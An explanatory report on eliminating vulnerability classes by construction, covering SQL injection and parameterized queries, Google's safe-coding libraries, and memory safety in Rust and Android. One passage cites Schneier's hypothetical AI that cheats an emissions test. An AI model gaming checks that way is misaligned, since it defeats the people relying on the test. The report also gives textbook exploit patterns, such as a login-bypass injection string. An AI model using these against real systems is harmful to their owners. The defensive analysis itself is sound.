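# Removing whole classes of software vulnerability by construction, and whether attack spaces can be closed

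## What does it mean to remove a class of vulnerability by construction?

A software vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker break a system's security policy, for example by reading private data, altering records or taking over the machine. Many new vulnerabilities repeat old mistakes, and the usual response is to find and fix each one. A smaller body of work changes the programming language, library or processor so that programmers cannot make the mistake or the mistake can do no harm. Engineers call this removing a whole class of vulnerability by construction.

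Four defenses of this sort are mature enough to judge. Parameterized queries separate the text users type from the commands a database executes. Memory-safe languages, such as Rust and Java, stop a program from accessing memory it shouldn't. CHERI is a processor design that enforces similar limits in hardware. seL4 is a kernel, the core of an operating system, and its developers have proved mathematically that its code behaves as specified.

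### Single flaws and kinds of flaw

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) define a vulnerability more exactly, as an instance of one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. An exploit is the input or code that makes use of a vulnerability, and many vulnerabilities never have one. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (2026), Carlini, Cheng and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic describe a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video-decoding library. A crafted file can make FFmpeg write a few bytes in the wrong place and crash, but the team thought a working exploit would be hard to build.

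The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) program gives each publicly disclosed flaw an identifier, so that vendors, researchers and customers know they are discussing the same one. Two flaws generally get separate identifiers if a vendor could fix either without fixing the other. The catalogue began with 321 records in 1999 and held over 240,000 by October 2024, according to MITRE's *CVE Program Celebrates 25 Years of Impact in Cybersecurity*.

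MITRE, an American non-profit, also runs a catalogue of the underlying mistakes, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). MITRE's *News & Events* (2026) announced version 5.0, which lists 956 weaknesses, on October 28. Each CVE record describes one hole in one product and can be matched to the CWE entry for the kind of error behind it, so holes can be counted by cause. Infosecurity Magazine's *Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses of 2025 Revealed* reports that MITRE sorted the causes of 39,080 CVE records for its 2025 list of the most dangerous weaknesses. Cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's script runs in another user's browser, came first. SQL injection, in which an attacker's text becomes part of a database command, came second.

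Here, a vulnerability class is a set of flaws that share one root cause. (CWE reserves "class" for very abstract entries such as "uncontrolled resource consumption".) One flaw can lead to another. For example, a program may miscalculate how much memory it needs because a number grew too large for its storage, and then write past the end of the memory it obtained. MITRE's *CWE Glossary* describes this as a chain of two weaknesses, an integer overflow that leads to a buffer overflow, while the CVE Program counts it as a single vulnerability. A defense can therefore prevent the buffer overflow without fixing the integer overflow.

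### Three responses to a buffer overflow

Suppose a server written in C reserves a 64-byte buffer in memory for a user's name and copies the input into it without checking its length. If an attacker sends 200 bytes, the extra 136 overwrite neighboring memory, which may hold the return address, where the program will jump when it finishes the current function. By choosing those bytes carefully, the attacker can make the program run their own instructions.

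The programmer can patch this flaw with a test that rejects long names. That repairs only one copying operation in one program, and even a careful programmer can get such a test wrong. *Safe Coding* (Kern, 2025) gives the example of a C function that adds two non-negative numbers to find a position in a 42-element array, then tests that the sum is neither negative nor too large. If the sum exceeds the largest integer that fits, it wraps around to a negative number, which the test should catch. But the C standard places no requirement on a program whose signed integers overflow, so a compiler may assume that overflow never happens and delete the test as redundant. The widely used compiler gcc does this, and the compiled program reads far outside the array.

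Automated search finds flaws sooner. Fuzzing, for instance, feeds a program generated inputs until something breaks. But each flaw still needs its own repair, and the number of recorded flaws is growing fast. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities*, a running count of CVE records, shows about 47,800 for 2025 and more than 106,000 for the first eleven months of 2026. Researchers whose forecast SecurityBrief reported attribute this year's rise to AI-assisted discovery and changes in reporting, and see no broad decline in software quality. Repairing flaws one at a time has also not eliminated the old kinds. *Categorically Unsafe Software*, which Lord, Cable and Zabierek wrote as advisers at the US cybersecurity agency CISA, compares MITRE's 2007 list of 13 "unforgivable" kinds of vulnerability with its 2023 analysis of stubborn ones, and finds most of the 13 still present in some form.

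A mitigation makes a flaw harder to exploit without removing it. For example, a stack canary is a secret value that the compiler places between a buffer and the return address. An overflow that reaches the return address overwrites the canary first, and the program halts when it detects the change. An attacker who learns the secret value, or who can overwrite the address without touching the canary, can still exploit the flaw. Such protections also slow programs down, and Google's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024) notes that the slowdown sometimes prevents their use.

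How much protection a mitigation provides depends on the attacker's skill, which can change quickly. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 had found a set of flaws in the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript, but it turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, the newer model produced 181 working exploits.

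The remaining option is to make the overflow impossible. In a memory-safe language, an array carries its own length, and the language checks every position against that length before it reads or writes. (The compiler can drop the check where it can prove that the position is always in range.) The 200-byte name now causes a controlled error instead of overwriting the neighboring memory, and even a skilled attacker has no overflow to exploit. A class of vulnerability is "closed by construction" when, wherever the defense applies and its assumptions hold, programmers cannot write an instance of the class, or an instance cannot take effect. A program that tries to store a long name in a short array still contains a bug, and an attacker may still be able to crash it.

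### Safe coding at Google

Christoph Kern, a security engineer at Google, has described how a company can get this result across a very large body of code. He starts with operations that are safe only if the programmer ensures that some condition holds. He calls these operations risky and the condition a safety precondition. Reading an array element in C is risky because the position must lie inside the array. Passing a string to a database as a command is risky because the string must not contain untrusted text.

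Whether the condition holds often depends on code elsewhere in the program. Kern's earlier article, *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety* (2024), describes a developer who notices that a program never releases certain blocks of memory and adds a line to release them. Code in another part of the program, which the developer may never have seen, still uses one of those blocks later, so the fix creates a use-after-free, a dangerous memory error. Similarly, a function that passes its argument directly to a risky operation becomes risky itself, and so do the functions that call it, until safety depends on everyone understanding the entire program. Kern concludes that training cannot solve this, because even experts who know the error well will sometimes make it when they have thousands of opportunities.

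Google's remedy is to confine risky operations to what Kern calls safe abstractions. These are modules whose public functions place no safety preconditions on the caller, and whose internal code ensures the preconditions of every risky operation inside them. Rust's array type, Vec, is an example. In simplified form, it holds a private pointer to a stretch of memory and a private length. Its lookup function checks that the requested position is below the length, but this makes the lookup safe only if the pointer leads to that many valid elements. The code that creates a Vec establishes this property, its other functions preserve it, and ordinary code outside the module cannot access the private fields. A property that holds for every value of a type for as long as the value exists is called a type invariant.

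The reasoning comes from formal verification, the practice of proving programs correct. Its standard notation, the Hoare triple {P} S {Q}, means that if condition P holds before the program fragment S runs, then Q holds afterwards. For the array lookup, with position i, the triple is roughly:

{the pointer leads to *len* valid elements} stop unless i < *len* {the pointer leads to *len* valid elements, and i < *len*}

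The risky read needs exactly the condition on the right. The type invariant and the test each supply half of it. Position i cannot be negative because its type has no negative values. An expert has to work through this argument once, for a few lines of code. Everyone else only has to pass values of the right type, which the compiler checks on every build. A program made up only of ordinary code without risky operations and abstractions that are actually safe is free of the errors in question.

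Tools must enforce the boundary, since one careless use of a risky operation outside the reviewed modules would invalidate the argument. Google's build checks reject such uses by default and direct the developer to a safe alternative. A module that needs an exception must go on a central list, so that specialists can review it first. Hansen and Kern (2024), in *Tackling cybersecurity vulnerabilities through Secure by Design*, describe the aim as moving responsibility from individual developers to the system of languages, libraries and tools. Google credits the method with nearly eliminating injection flaws from the applications that use it.

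Safe coding still falls short of a proof. Most of the expert reasoning is informal, and Kern presents the approach as a good trade-off between cost and assurance. He also limits it to accidental errors by well-intentioned developers, since a determined programmer could still defeat the interface.

### Four questions for any such defense

A claim that a class of vulnerability is closed always comes with conditions. Readers can identify them by asking what exactly the defense guarantees, how much deployed software it covers, what people must trust for the guarantee to hold, and what remains outside it.

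A guarantee is the exact property that a defense enforces for all inputs, and it is usually much narrower than "secure". Kern defines safety only relative to a chosen set of bad behaviors. A checked array, for example, rules out access beyond its bounds, but a program that uses it can still halt at a bad moment or send records to the wrong person.

Coverage is the share of deployed software or hardware to which the guarantee applies. Old code tends to stay in service for years after a better method appears, even where the method was invented. Some older components of Google's web applications are exempt from the new rules until someone rewrites them, and *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety* attributes part of the company's remaining cross-site scripting risk to those exemptions. A class of vulnerability can therefore be very rare in one company's products and still rank first worldwide.

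The trusted base is everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. For the checked array, this includes the compiler, the processor and the array type's own code. It also includes any unsafe code elsewhere in the program, since that code could overwrite the array's private fields. Unsafe code means the marked parts of a Rust program where the programmer, rather than the compiler, is responsible for memory safety. Some other languages protect private fields less well. Java, for example, has a feature called reflection that lets one part of a program alter another's private data. A compiler or proof checker can also have a soundness hole, a flaw that makes it accept something its own rules should reject.

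The harms that the guarantee does not address are harder to list. They include stolen passwords, badly designed permissions, and side channels, which leak information through timing, power use or other effects that the program's logic does not describe. A defense that rests on a proof may also have a specification gap, a difference between what its developers proved and what its users need. Kern grants that formal proofs are "only as strong as the assumptions they are built on".

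### The dispute

Security specialists disagree about how much closing classes of vulnerability would help against an attacker far more capable than any human. Some are doubtful because attackers have kept inventing new techniques, and Google calls them "seemingly infinitely creative". In *When AIs Start Hacking*, the security writer Bruce Schneier considers an AI told to meet a car's emissions targets. It might cheat the test, as Volkswagen did, because nobody had told it not to. Schneier expects that there will always be hacks nobody anticipated, and on this view a superhuman attacker would find more of them. Others point to classes that engineers have already closed, and to an argument that does not require anyone to foresee the attack. The essay *Subversion resistance for free from formal verification* imagines an internet service with a proof that it only ever returns positive numbers.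 If a trick let an attacker run arbitrary code inside the service, the attacker could make it return zero. The proof therefore rules out any such trick, including those nobody has thought of.

Each case is weaker than it first looks. Google's remark about creativity concerns mitigations, which leave a real flaw in place, so it is poor evidence about defenses that remove the flaw. The argument from proof covers only the behavior that the specification describes, and the essay concedes that designers have overlooked whole dimensions of behavior, such as timing that leaks secrets. The two sides could agree that no attacker, however intelligent, can overflow a correctly checked array. They disagree about how much a very intelligent attacker could do without an overflow.

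## How completely have parameterized queries closed SQL injection?

Business software usually keeps its records in a database and sends it commands in SQL, the standard database language. Many commands must include text a user typed, such as a name to look up. If a program joins that text directly into the command, the user can write part of the command, which is called SQL injection. Parameterized queries prevent this by sending the command and the user's text separately. MySQL, one of the most widely used databases, has supported them since 2004, yet people still find thousands of new SQL injection flaws every year.

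### One login query, written two ways

A toy website might check a login by joining the contents of two boxes, name and password, into a command. (A real site would compare scrambled passwords, but the flaw works the same way.) If Alice types her details, the database receives:

```
SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = 'alice' AND password = 'rose42'
```

The quotation marks show the database where each value begins and ends. An attacker can supply a quotation mark too. If the attacker types `admin' --` as the name and leaves the password empty, the command becomes:

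```
SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = 'admin' --' AND password = ''
```

The attacker's quotation mark ends the name early. Two hyphens start a comment in SQL, so the database ignores the rest of the line, including the password test. The site then logs the attacker in as the administrator. Other inputs can read or change records unrelated to logins. *Building Secure and Reliable Systems*, a book by Google engineers, describes a password-reset form where a crafted reset code lets an attacker replace the administrator's password.

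The parameterized version contains placeholders instead of values:

```
SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = ? AND password = ?
```

The program sends this text first. The database parses it into a tree that represents a search of the table "users" with two equality tests joined by AND. Each question mark becomes a slot in the tree that can hold only a value. The program then sends the name and password in a separate message. The database puts them into the slots, which programmers call binding the parameters, and runs the query. It never parses the bound values as SQL, so an attacker who types `admin' --` only makes it search for a user with that exact name.

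When a program joins a user's value to its own query text, the database parses the combined text into a tree, and a suitable value can change the tree's shape. With a bound parameter, the database parses only the developer's text, which has a placeholder where the value will go. It builds the tree before the value arrives, so no input, however clever, can change the tree's shape.

Binding therefore guarantees that a value cannot change the structure of the query it is bound to, but the guarantee covers only that query. If a program binds a user's name when storing it and later concatenates the stored name into the text of another query, the second query is open to attack.

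The older defense is to escape the user's text, for example by doubling every quotation mark so that the database reads it as an ordinary character. Escaping works only if the escaping function and the database's parser interpret every character the same way, in every text encoding and every part of the query. CISA and FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024), an alert to software makers, describes this kind of input cleaning as brittle, hard to enforce at scale and often possible to bypass.

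### Parts of a query that a program cannot bind

A placeholder can stand for a value but not for the name of a table or column. The database needs those names when it builds the tree, because they determine what data it will search and whether the user has permission. This limit commonly affects sorting. A shop may let customers sort products by price or date, and the chosen column has to appear in the query's ORDER BY clause. If the program binds the word "price" there, the database sorts every row by the same text, which has no effect on their order.

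Developers therefore often insert the name by hand, and some do it unsafely. A February 2026 record in the public vulnerability database GCVE describes a critical SQL injection flaw of this kind in FacturaScripts, an open-source accounting program. Its API let attackers inject commands through the ORDER BY clause. The safe method is to keep a fixed list of column names in the source code and use the customer's choice only to select from that list.

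Stored procedures, which are routines that the database holds and runs on request, are another gap. An application can bind every argument it passes to a procedure, but if the procedure joins those arguments into a new query and executes it, the injection happens inside the database. The application's code would look safe to a reviewer.

### Drivers that imitate binding

Some database drivers, the libraries that connect programs to databases, offer placeholders but don't use the database's own binding. Instead, they escape each value and write it into the query text before sending the query. Server logs in *Hack the Elephant One Bite at a Time*, PT SWARM's study of PHP database drivers, show the difference. With real binding, a MySQL server receives a "prepare" message with a question mark in place of the value, then an "execute" message with the value. With imitated binding, it receives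 a single query in which the driver has already put the value between quotation marks.

PDO, PHP's standard database interface, imitates binding by default when it connects to MySQL, writing escaped values into the query text itself. To find the placeholders, it must skip question marks inside comments and quoted strings, so it contains its own small SQL parser. *A Novel Technique for SQL Injection in PDO's Prepared Statements* (hashkitten, 2025) shows that when this parser and the database disagree about where a quoted name ends, PDO may write a correctly escaped value into a position where that escaping gives no protection.

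The attack works only on queries that combine placeholders with user text that the developer escaped and inserted by hand, as developers often do with column names. Switching to real binding stops it. PHP 8.3 and earlier are easier targets because they use one parser, modeled on MySQL, for every database. hashkitten adds that developers who use PostgreSQL quite often turn on imitated binding because they expect it to be faster.

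PostgreSQL's driver for Java had a related flaw, which its maintainers fixed in February 2024. According to NVD's *CVE-2024-1597* (2024), the US government's record of the flaw, it affected only a non-default "simple" mode, in which the driver wrote values into the query text. If a developer had placed a minus sign directly before a placeholder and the user supplied a negative number, the two hyphens began a comment, much as in the login example. According to the maintainers' advisory, which Docker's *CVE-2024-1597* reproduces, the query also needed a second placeholder, for text, on the same line, and the attacker had to control both values.

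Escaping functions have failed as well. PostgreSQL's *CVE-2025-1094* describes four functions in the database's own library that did not neutralize quotation marks in wrongly encoded text. Programs were exposed mainly if they passed the escaped text to psql, the database's interactive terminal. PT SWARM found a subtler case in PHP's driver for the Firebird database. The driver uses real binding, but it first rebuilds the query text, and until a fix in May 2026 it could lose a closing quotation mark if a correctly quoted value contained a certain unusual character. Programs that bound their values were not affected, because those values never passed through the faulty step.

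Real binding can fail too, if the driver gets the boundary between two messages wrong. In 2024 the maintainers of pgx, a PostgreSQL driver for Go, fixed a flaw (CVE-2024-27304) in which a message larger than four gigabytes overflowed its length field. The server could then mistake part of an attacker's value for a new command. So the trusted base of a parameterized query includes the driver and the database server. It is larger when the driver imitates binding, because a second parser and an escaping function must also be correct.

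### How common SQL injection still is

SQL injection rose from third place to second in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses*, the latest edition, which draws on CVE records published between June 2024 and June 2025. In *XSS Ranked #1 Top Threat of 2025 by MITRE and CISA*, Helme counted 3,758 SQL injection records in the raw data, roughly a tenth of the total. Only cross-site scripting (XSS) had more, with 7,303. GCVE's *CWE-89* page lists 28,895 SQL injection records across all years.

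The number of SQL injection records rose by almost 1,000 from one edition of the CWE Top 25 to the next, but that is weak evidence that developers are making the mistake more often. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025) points out that the total number of CVE records grew too. The organizations that publish the records also named the cause in 67% of them, up from 53% a year earlier.

The number of CVE records also depends on who is looking for flaws. Jerry Gamblin's analysis of the 2025 records, reported by The Stack, found that two companies specializing in security for plug-ins to the website software WordPress had become leading sources of new records. A count of records gives a flaw in a plug-in with a few hundred users the same weight as a flaw in a product that many banks use.

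A rough comparison with known attacks suggests that many of the recorded SQL injection flaws are minor. The comparison below sets Helme's counts beside MITRE's figures for CISA's catalog of vulnerabilities that attackers have used.

| Class | CVE records | Known to be exploited | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | 7,303 | 7 | 1 in 1,040 |
| SQL injection | 3,758 | 4 | 1 in 940 |
| Operating-system command injection | 748 | 20 | 1 in 37 |
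| Use-after-free | 642 | 14 | 1 in 46 |

The catalog misses attacks that nobody noticed or reported, so the true ratios are higher. Still, a recorded SQL injection flaw was about one-twentieth as likely as a recorded use-after-free flaw to appear in the catalog.

The exceptions can be very damaging. In 2023 the extortion group Cl0p used SQL injection against MOVEit, Progress Software's file-transfer product, and stole data from organizations that used it. Security Boulevard's *CISA, FBI Push Software Developers to Eliminate SQL Injection Flaws* (2024) cites the security company Emsisoft's count of 2,769 organizations and almost 95 million people affected. Progress issued patches for three critical vulnerabilities in about two weeks.

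The attack prompted CISA and the FBI to publish their alert in March 2024. They asked executives at software companies to order a formal review of their code and, if it found SQL injection flaws, to begin eliminating the whole class from current and future products. They noted that the industry had known how to do this for decades. The agencies recommended that companies tell developers to use parameterized queries, and also supply libraries that make the safe method the default and automatically check every proposed change to the code.

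SQL injection has persisted since the alert. In August 2026, CISA added a critical SQL injection flaw in Metabase, a data-analysis tool, to its catalog of exploited vulnerabilities. The flaw let attackers gain administrator access without logging in and copy sensitive data, according to SC Media's *CISA adds Metabase, Windows and Cisco Secure Firewall flaws to exploited vulnerabilities* (2026). The same month, CISA published a review of fiscal years 2024 and 2025. Zorz (2026) reports in *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* that 41.5% of the catalog's entries belong to "stubborn" kinds of weakness that have been on MITRE's list nearly every year since 2019. The review attributes their persistence to company culture and slow adoption of known remedies, not to an unsolved technical problem.

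### Making the safe query the only one that compiles

In most programming languages, parameterized queries are optional. The function that sends a query accepts any string and cannot distinguish one written entirely by a developer from one that includes user input. A company can require everyone to use placeholders, but that rule is subject to the same limits Kern described for training.

Google changed the function instead, as part of the safe-coding program described earlier. Its developers query Spanner, the company's database, through functions that accept only a type called TrustedSqlString, not ordinary strings. Developers can build a TrustedSqlString from text written in the program's source code or from other trusted sources, such as reviewed configuration files. The type has no function for appending an arbitrary string.

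The book sketches how this could work in Go. The library defines a special string type and keeps its name private. The Go compiler automatically converts text written in quotation marks in the code to this type. It doesn't convert strings held in variables, and code outside the library can't convert them explicitly because it can't refer to the private name. Anything a user types reaches the program in a variable, so adding it to a query causes a compiler error, and the developer has to bind it as a parameter. For Java, Google gets the same effect with an extra check during compilation.

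Developers can still vary the text of a query. A search page can append the fixed text `AND city = @city` when a customer has chosen a city, and then bind the city's name. For column names and sort orders, which binding alone cannot protect, the program can likewise use the customer's choice to select one of several fragments the developer wrote, so the customer's text never enters the query.

Some programs need to run SQL that their users write, such as a tool in which analysts query their own data. Google keeps a separate package for these programs, named "unsafequery", which accepts any string but requires a security engineer's approval. Only a small fraction of the company's queries use it. Engineers take turns reviewing requests part-time, with one on duty at a time for hundreds to thousands of developers.

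The type would have blocked the attacks on PHP's drivers, which all relied on user text inside the query string. It would not have blocked the attack on PostgreSQL's Java driver, where the developer had written the entire vulnerable query and bound both values. Enforcement ensures that developers use binding everywhere, but it can't fix errors in how a driver binds values.

### The harder case of web pages

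Google applied the same idea to cross-site scripting, which is harder to prevent because HTML, the language of web pages, has no equivalent of binding. The browser receives a page as a single text that mixes markup and data. If a customer enters a script instead of an address and the site inserts it into a page, the next viewer's browser will run it.

The site has to escape the address, and the right way to do so depends on where on the page it appears. Escaping angle brackets is enough in ordinary text but not in a link, because an attacker can supply a web address beginning with "javascript:", which is itself code and needs no brackets.

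Google's libraries therefore have a separate type for each context. SafeHtml holds text that can safely appear as page content, SafeUrl holds an address that is safe to follow, and TrustedResourceUrl holds an address from which the page may load a script. Only reviewed functions can create these values. A template system builds most of the more complicated pages. It parses the developer's template, works out the context of each gap, and either escapes a plain string for that context or requires a value of the right type. For example, it rejects a plain string in a gap for a script's address. If users write HTML, a sanitizer removes every element it can't show to be safe.

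Scripts that run in the browser can also change a page without going through the server's templates. To cover these scripts, Google proposed Trusted Types, a web standard that lets the browser reject plain strings passed to its risky operations.

Here, as with imitated binding, the software writes each value into text and depends on correct escaping. But the escaping code has access to each value's context, and a few specialists maintain it for the whole company. A mistake in that code could affect many applications, though the specialists could also fix it for all of them at once.

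### What Google reports

*Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety* calls SQL injection "essentially a nonissue" in Google's internal code but gives no count. For XSS, it reports that ten years earlier Google was finding tens of vulnerabilities a year in each large web application, such as Gmail, and that the number across all applications built on the new frameworks is now in the low single digits. Some large services, including the web version of Google Photos, have never had an XSS vulnerability reported.

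The approach appears to need only a modest staff for a company of Google's size. *High-Confidence, Scalable Secure Development*, Google's statement to the US standards agency NIST, reports that about a dozen full-time security engineers maintain the libraries and review exceptions for more than ten thousand developers.

These are Google's own figures about its own method, and they count only the flaws that somebody found. Google had no comparison group, and testing tools and browsers also improved over the decade. The result is still credible. A fall from tens of flaws per application to a handful across all of them is too large for better testing to explain easily, and Google has paid outside researchers to report such flaws since 2010, so a lack of reports is some evidence that few remain. Anyone can also check the mechanism by confirming that a Go compiler rejects a variable where the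 library requires a literal. The figures are weaker evidence that a company with fewer specialists, or with millions of lines of code it did not write, could get the same result at a similar cost.

### Failed guarantee or missing coverage?

Very little of the remaining SQL injection comes from parameterized queries failing. The five driver and escaping flaws described above were found over a little more than two years, while SQL injection produced thousands of CVE records a year. The list is surely incomplete, but even a hundred such flaws a year would make up less than 3% of the total. Counting records understates their importance, since one driver can serve thousands of applications, but each of the five required either an unusual setting, an enormous message, or text that the developer had joined in by hand.

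The share of SQL injection vulnerabilities that comes from column names, stored procedures and other places that binding doesn't cover is harder to estimate. MITRE's category includes any query whose structure outside input can change, so its counts don't show whether the developer could have used a placeholder. Google's experience suggests that the cases without a placeholder can be closed, because its query type covers column names and sort orders, and few of its queries need an exception.

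Most of the remaining vulnerabilities come from code that doesn't use parameterized queries. Lord and colleagues observe that some companies appear to have eliminated SQL injection entirely while the industry as a whole has made too little progress, though both have had the technique for two decades. At Google, the difference came from no longer letting developers pass ordinary strings as queries. Few makers of general-purpose database libraries have done the same. A library that stopped accepting ordinary strings would break many working programs, including those whose queries are safe.

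## How far have memory-safe languages removed memory corruption?

Most of today's operating systems, browsers and network services are written in C and C++, which leave programmers to manage memory by hand. According to guidance from CISA and partner agencies, memory errors account for about 70% of Microsoft's CVE records from 2006 to 2018 and a similar share of the vulnerabilities in Google's Chromium browser. Google has steered new Android development toward memory-safe languages since about 2019. Memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to less than 20% in 2025.

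### Spatial and temporal errors

A spatial memory error occurs when a program accesses memory outside an object's bounds, as in the name buffer overflow described earlier. CISA compares it to asking for item 11, or item −1, from a list of ten.

A temporal memory error, or use-after-free, is an access to an object after the program has freed it. Suppose a server written in C keeps a record for each connected customer, and two parts of the program hold pointers to the same record. When the customer disconnects, one part frees the record. The memory allocator soon reuses that block for something else, perhaps an incoming message. The other part still has its old pointer and reads the message as if it were the customer's record. If the record held the address of the function to run next, whoever sent the message can choose that address.

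Temporal errors are harder to prevent than spatial ones because, as in Kern's use-after-free example, they can depend on code anywhere in the program. In *Secure by Design*, Google's position paper on memory safety, Rebert and Kern (2024) see no realistic way for C++ to evolve into a language with rigorous guarantees that include temporal safety. They call a language rigorously memory-safe if code in its default subset cannot cause a spatial or temporal error, read uninitialized memory, or treat a value of one type as another.

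### Garbage collection

In Java, Go and many other languages, programmers never free memory themselves. A garbage collector running alongside the program starts from the variables in use, follows every pointer it finds, and reclaims only the objects it could not reach. If any part of the server still holds a pointer to the customer's record, the collector keeps the record. An ordinary pointer therefore can't outlive its object. For spatial errors, these languages rely on the array checks described earlier.

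A garbage collector uses processor time and memory, and it may interrupt the program at a bad moment. Rebert and Kern report that memory errors are rare in Go and Java but that garbage collection usually slows programs significantly. These drawbacks kept kernels, browsers and video decoders in C and C++ long after safer languages existed. Rust gets a similar guarantee of memory safety mainly from rules that its compiler checks before the program runs.

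### What the Rust compiler rejects

Every value in Rust has one owner, usually a variable, and the compiler inserts the code that frees the value when its owner goes out of use. Assigning the value to another variable moves the ownership. The compiler rejects this program:

```
let name = String::from("alice");
let record = name;
println!("{name}");
```

The second line makes `record` the owner of the text, so the third line can no longer use `name`. If both variables owned the text, the program would free it twice, which can corrupt the allocator's internal data.

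Code often needs to use a value without owning it. In Rust it can borrow the value through a reference, written with `&`. At any moment a value may have several references that only read it or a single reference that can change it, but not both, and no reference may outlive the value. These rules reject a subtler error:

```
let mut names = vec![String::from("alice")];
let first = &names[0];
names.push(String::from("bob"));
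println!("{first}");
```

The second line borrows the first name for reading, and the third adds a name to the list. If the list's block of memory is full, `push` allocates a larger block, moves the names there and frees the old one. The reference `first` would then point into freed memory, and the last line would read whatever that memory then contained.

A C++ compiler accepts the equivalent program, but Rust's compiler rejects this one because the third line changes the list while the last line still needs the reference. If the programmer swaps the last two lines, the program compiles, because nothing uses the reference after the change. The compiler also rejects some harmless programs, such as one whose list happens to have room for another name. But the check adds no work while the program runs.

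The compiler usually can't check array positions this way because they often depend on input, so Rust checks them at run time. For example, the Rust version of Binder, the Linux kernel driver that passes messages between Android programs, mishandled an empty list because it copied a convention from the C original. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-23194*, it could try to write eight bytes beyond the end of a buffer. A check blocked the write, and the driver returned an error code.

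### Why Rust has unsafe code

No compiler can check whether a hardware device will accept a value at some address, or whether a C function handles its arguments correctly. Some data structures also break the ownership rules, such as a doubly linked list, in which each element has two neighbors that both point to it. For these cases, programmers can mark a block of code as unsafe, which lets them use unchecked pointers and call functions with safety preconditions. The normal rules for references still apply inside the block.

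Programmers are supposed to wrap such a block in a safe abstraction, as Rust's array type does. A toy example is a function that returns the third number in a list:

```
fn third(values: &[u32]) -> Option<u32> {
    if values.len() > 2 {
        // SAFETY: the test above puts position 2 inside the list.
        Some(unsafe { *values.get_unchecked(2) })
    } else {
        None
    }
}
```

The function `get_unchecked` skips the bounds check, so its caller must ensure that the position is valid. The length test does so, and the comment records the argument for reviewers. Code that calls `third` cannot cause a memory error, whatever list it supplies. (A real program would use the ordinary checked lookup here.)

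The compiler won't detect an error in the comment, so every unsafe block is part of the program's trusted base, along with the compiler and standard library, which have also had flaws.

### Android's record

Annual counts show the change more clearly than shares do. TechRadar's *Google says Rust is the key to cutting Android vulnerabilities* quotes Google's figures of 223 memory-safety vulnerabilities in 2019 and 85 in 2022. The number rose slightly in 2023, when researchers reported an unusually high number of flaws of all kinds. Google (2024) counted 27 by September 2024 and projected 36 for the year, or 24% of the total.

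The 2025 share comes from *Rust in Android*, a post by the Google engineer Vander Stoep (2025). It covers changes to the Android platform in C, C++, Java, Kotlin and Rust, including open-source code that Google did not write, but not the apps people install or chip makers' closed-source code. The post appeared in November, but Vander Stoep expected the share to change little, because Android normally takes up to 90 days to patch a flaw and most of the year's patches were already known.

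The number of memory-safety vulnerabilities in Android fell by more than four-fifths between 2019 and 2024, a larger drop than in their share of the total. The share therefore did not fall only because other kinds of vulnerability became more common, though they probably did. If the 223 memory-safety vulnerabilities in 2019 were 76% of the total, Android had about 70 of other kinds that year. The same calculation gives about 114 for 2024.

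The new languages may not be the only cause of the improvement, since Google was also making its C and C++ code safer during these years and acknowledges that this may have helped. But the timing fits the change of language well. By 2025, Google's own developers were adding slightly more Rust than C++ to the platform, measured in net lines of code.

### A near miss and a thousandfold claim

In 2025 Google found a buffer overflow in the unsafe code of CrabbyAVIF, a Rust library that decodes images. If it had shipped, a malicious image might have let an attacker run code on a phone. The Hacker News gives its severity as 8.1 out of 10. Google caught it before any public release but still gave it an identifier, CVE-2025-48530, so that the patch would get high priority and staff could track it.

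Android's standard memory allocator, Scudo, would have made the flaw unexploitable anyway. It surrounds large blocks with guard pages, stretches of memory that no code may access. This overflow wrote one byte after another, so it would have hit a guard page and crashed the program before reaching any other object. The crash reports did not make clear that an overflow was the cause, which slowed the investigation. Google has since fixed the reporting. Some Android phones don't use Scudo, but Google is working with manufacturers to make it mandatory.

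Vander Stoep uses this near miss to estimate how much safer Rust is. One flaw in roughly 5 million lines of Rust is 0.2 per million, compared with Google's historical figure of about 1,000 per million for Android's C and C++ code. The ratio is 5,000, which Vander Stoep reports more cautiously as "more than 1000x".

An estimate based on one flaw is very uncertain. If flaws turn up at random, finding one is compatible (at the usual 95% level) with an expected number as high as 5.6, or 1.1 per million lines. Even that rate is about 900 times lower than the figure for C and C++.

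Another problem is that people have had less time to find flaws in the Rust code. If the average line is two years old and flaws take an average of 2.5 years to surface, the figure Google assumes in its modeling, people would have found about 55% of them. If flaws take eight years on average, people would have found only about 22%. The true density would then be four to five times the estimate, but the ratio would still be around 1,000.

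The two bodies of code also differ in more than language. Much of the C and C++ dates from before modern testing tools, and developers may have chosen easier components to write in Rust. A better comparison would be with new C++ code for similar tasks. The closest available evidence is how often teams roll back a change, or withdraw it because it caused problems. Among Google's Android developers, many of whom use both languages, medium and large Rust changes are rolled back about a quarter as often as C++ changes of similar size. If better programmers or easier tasks explained most of the thousandfold gap, Rust changes should also cause far fewer problems of other kinds, and the gap in rollbacks should be much larger than fourfold.

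Unsafe Rust code has turned out safer than many people feared. It makes up about 4% of Android's Rust, or about 200,000 lines. At the historical rate for C and C++, that much code would contain about 200 memory-safety vulnerabilities, but Google had found only one. Vander Stoep does not claim to know why, but suggests that small, isolated unsafe blocks are easier to reason about and get closer review.

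### Rust in the Linux kernel

The Linux kernel is a second large adopter, with a much shorter record. In December 2025 its maintainers assigned the first CVE for a flaw in the kernel's Rust code. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, noted that they had issued 159 for the C code on the same day (gregkh, 2025). The comparison is weak evidence of relative safety, since nearly all of the kernel is still in C.

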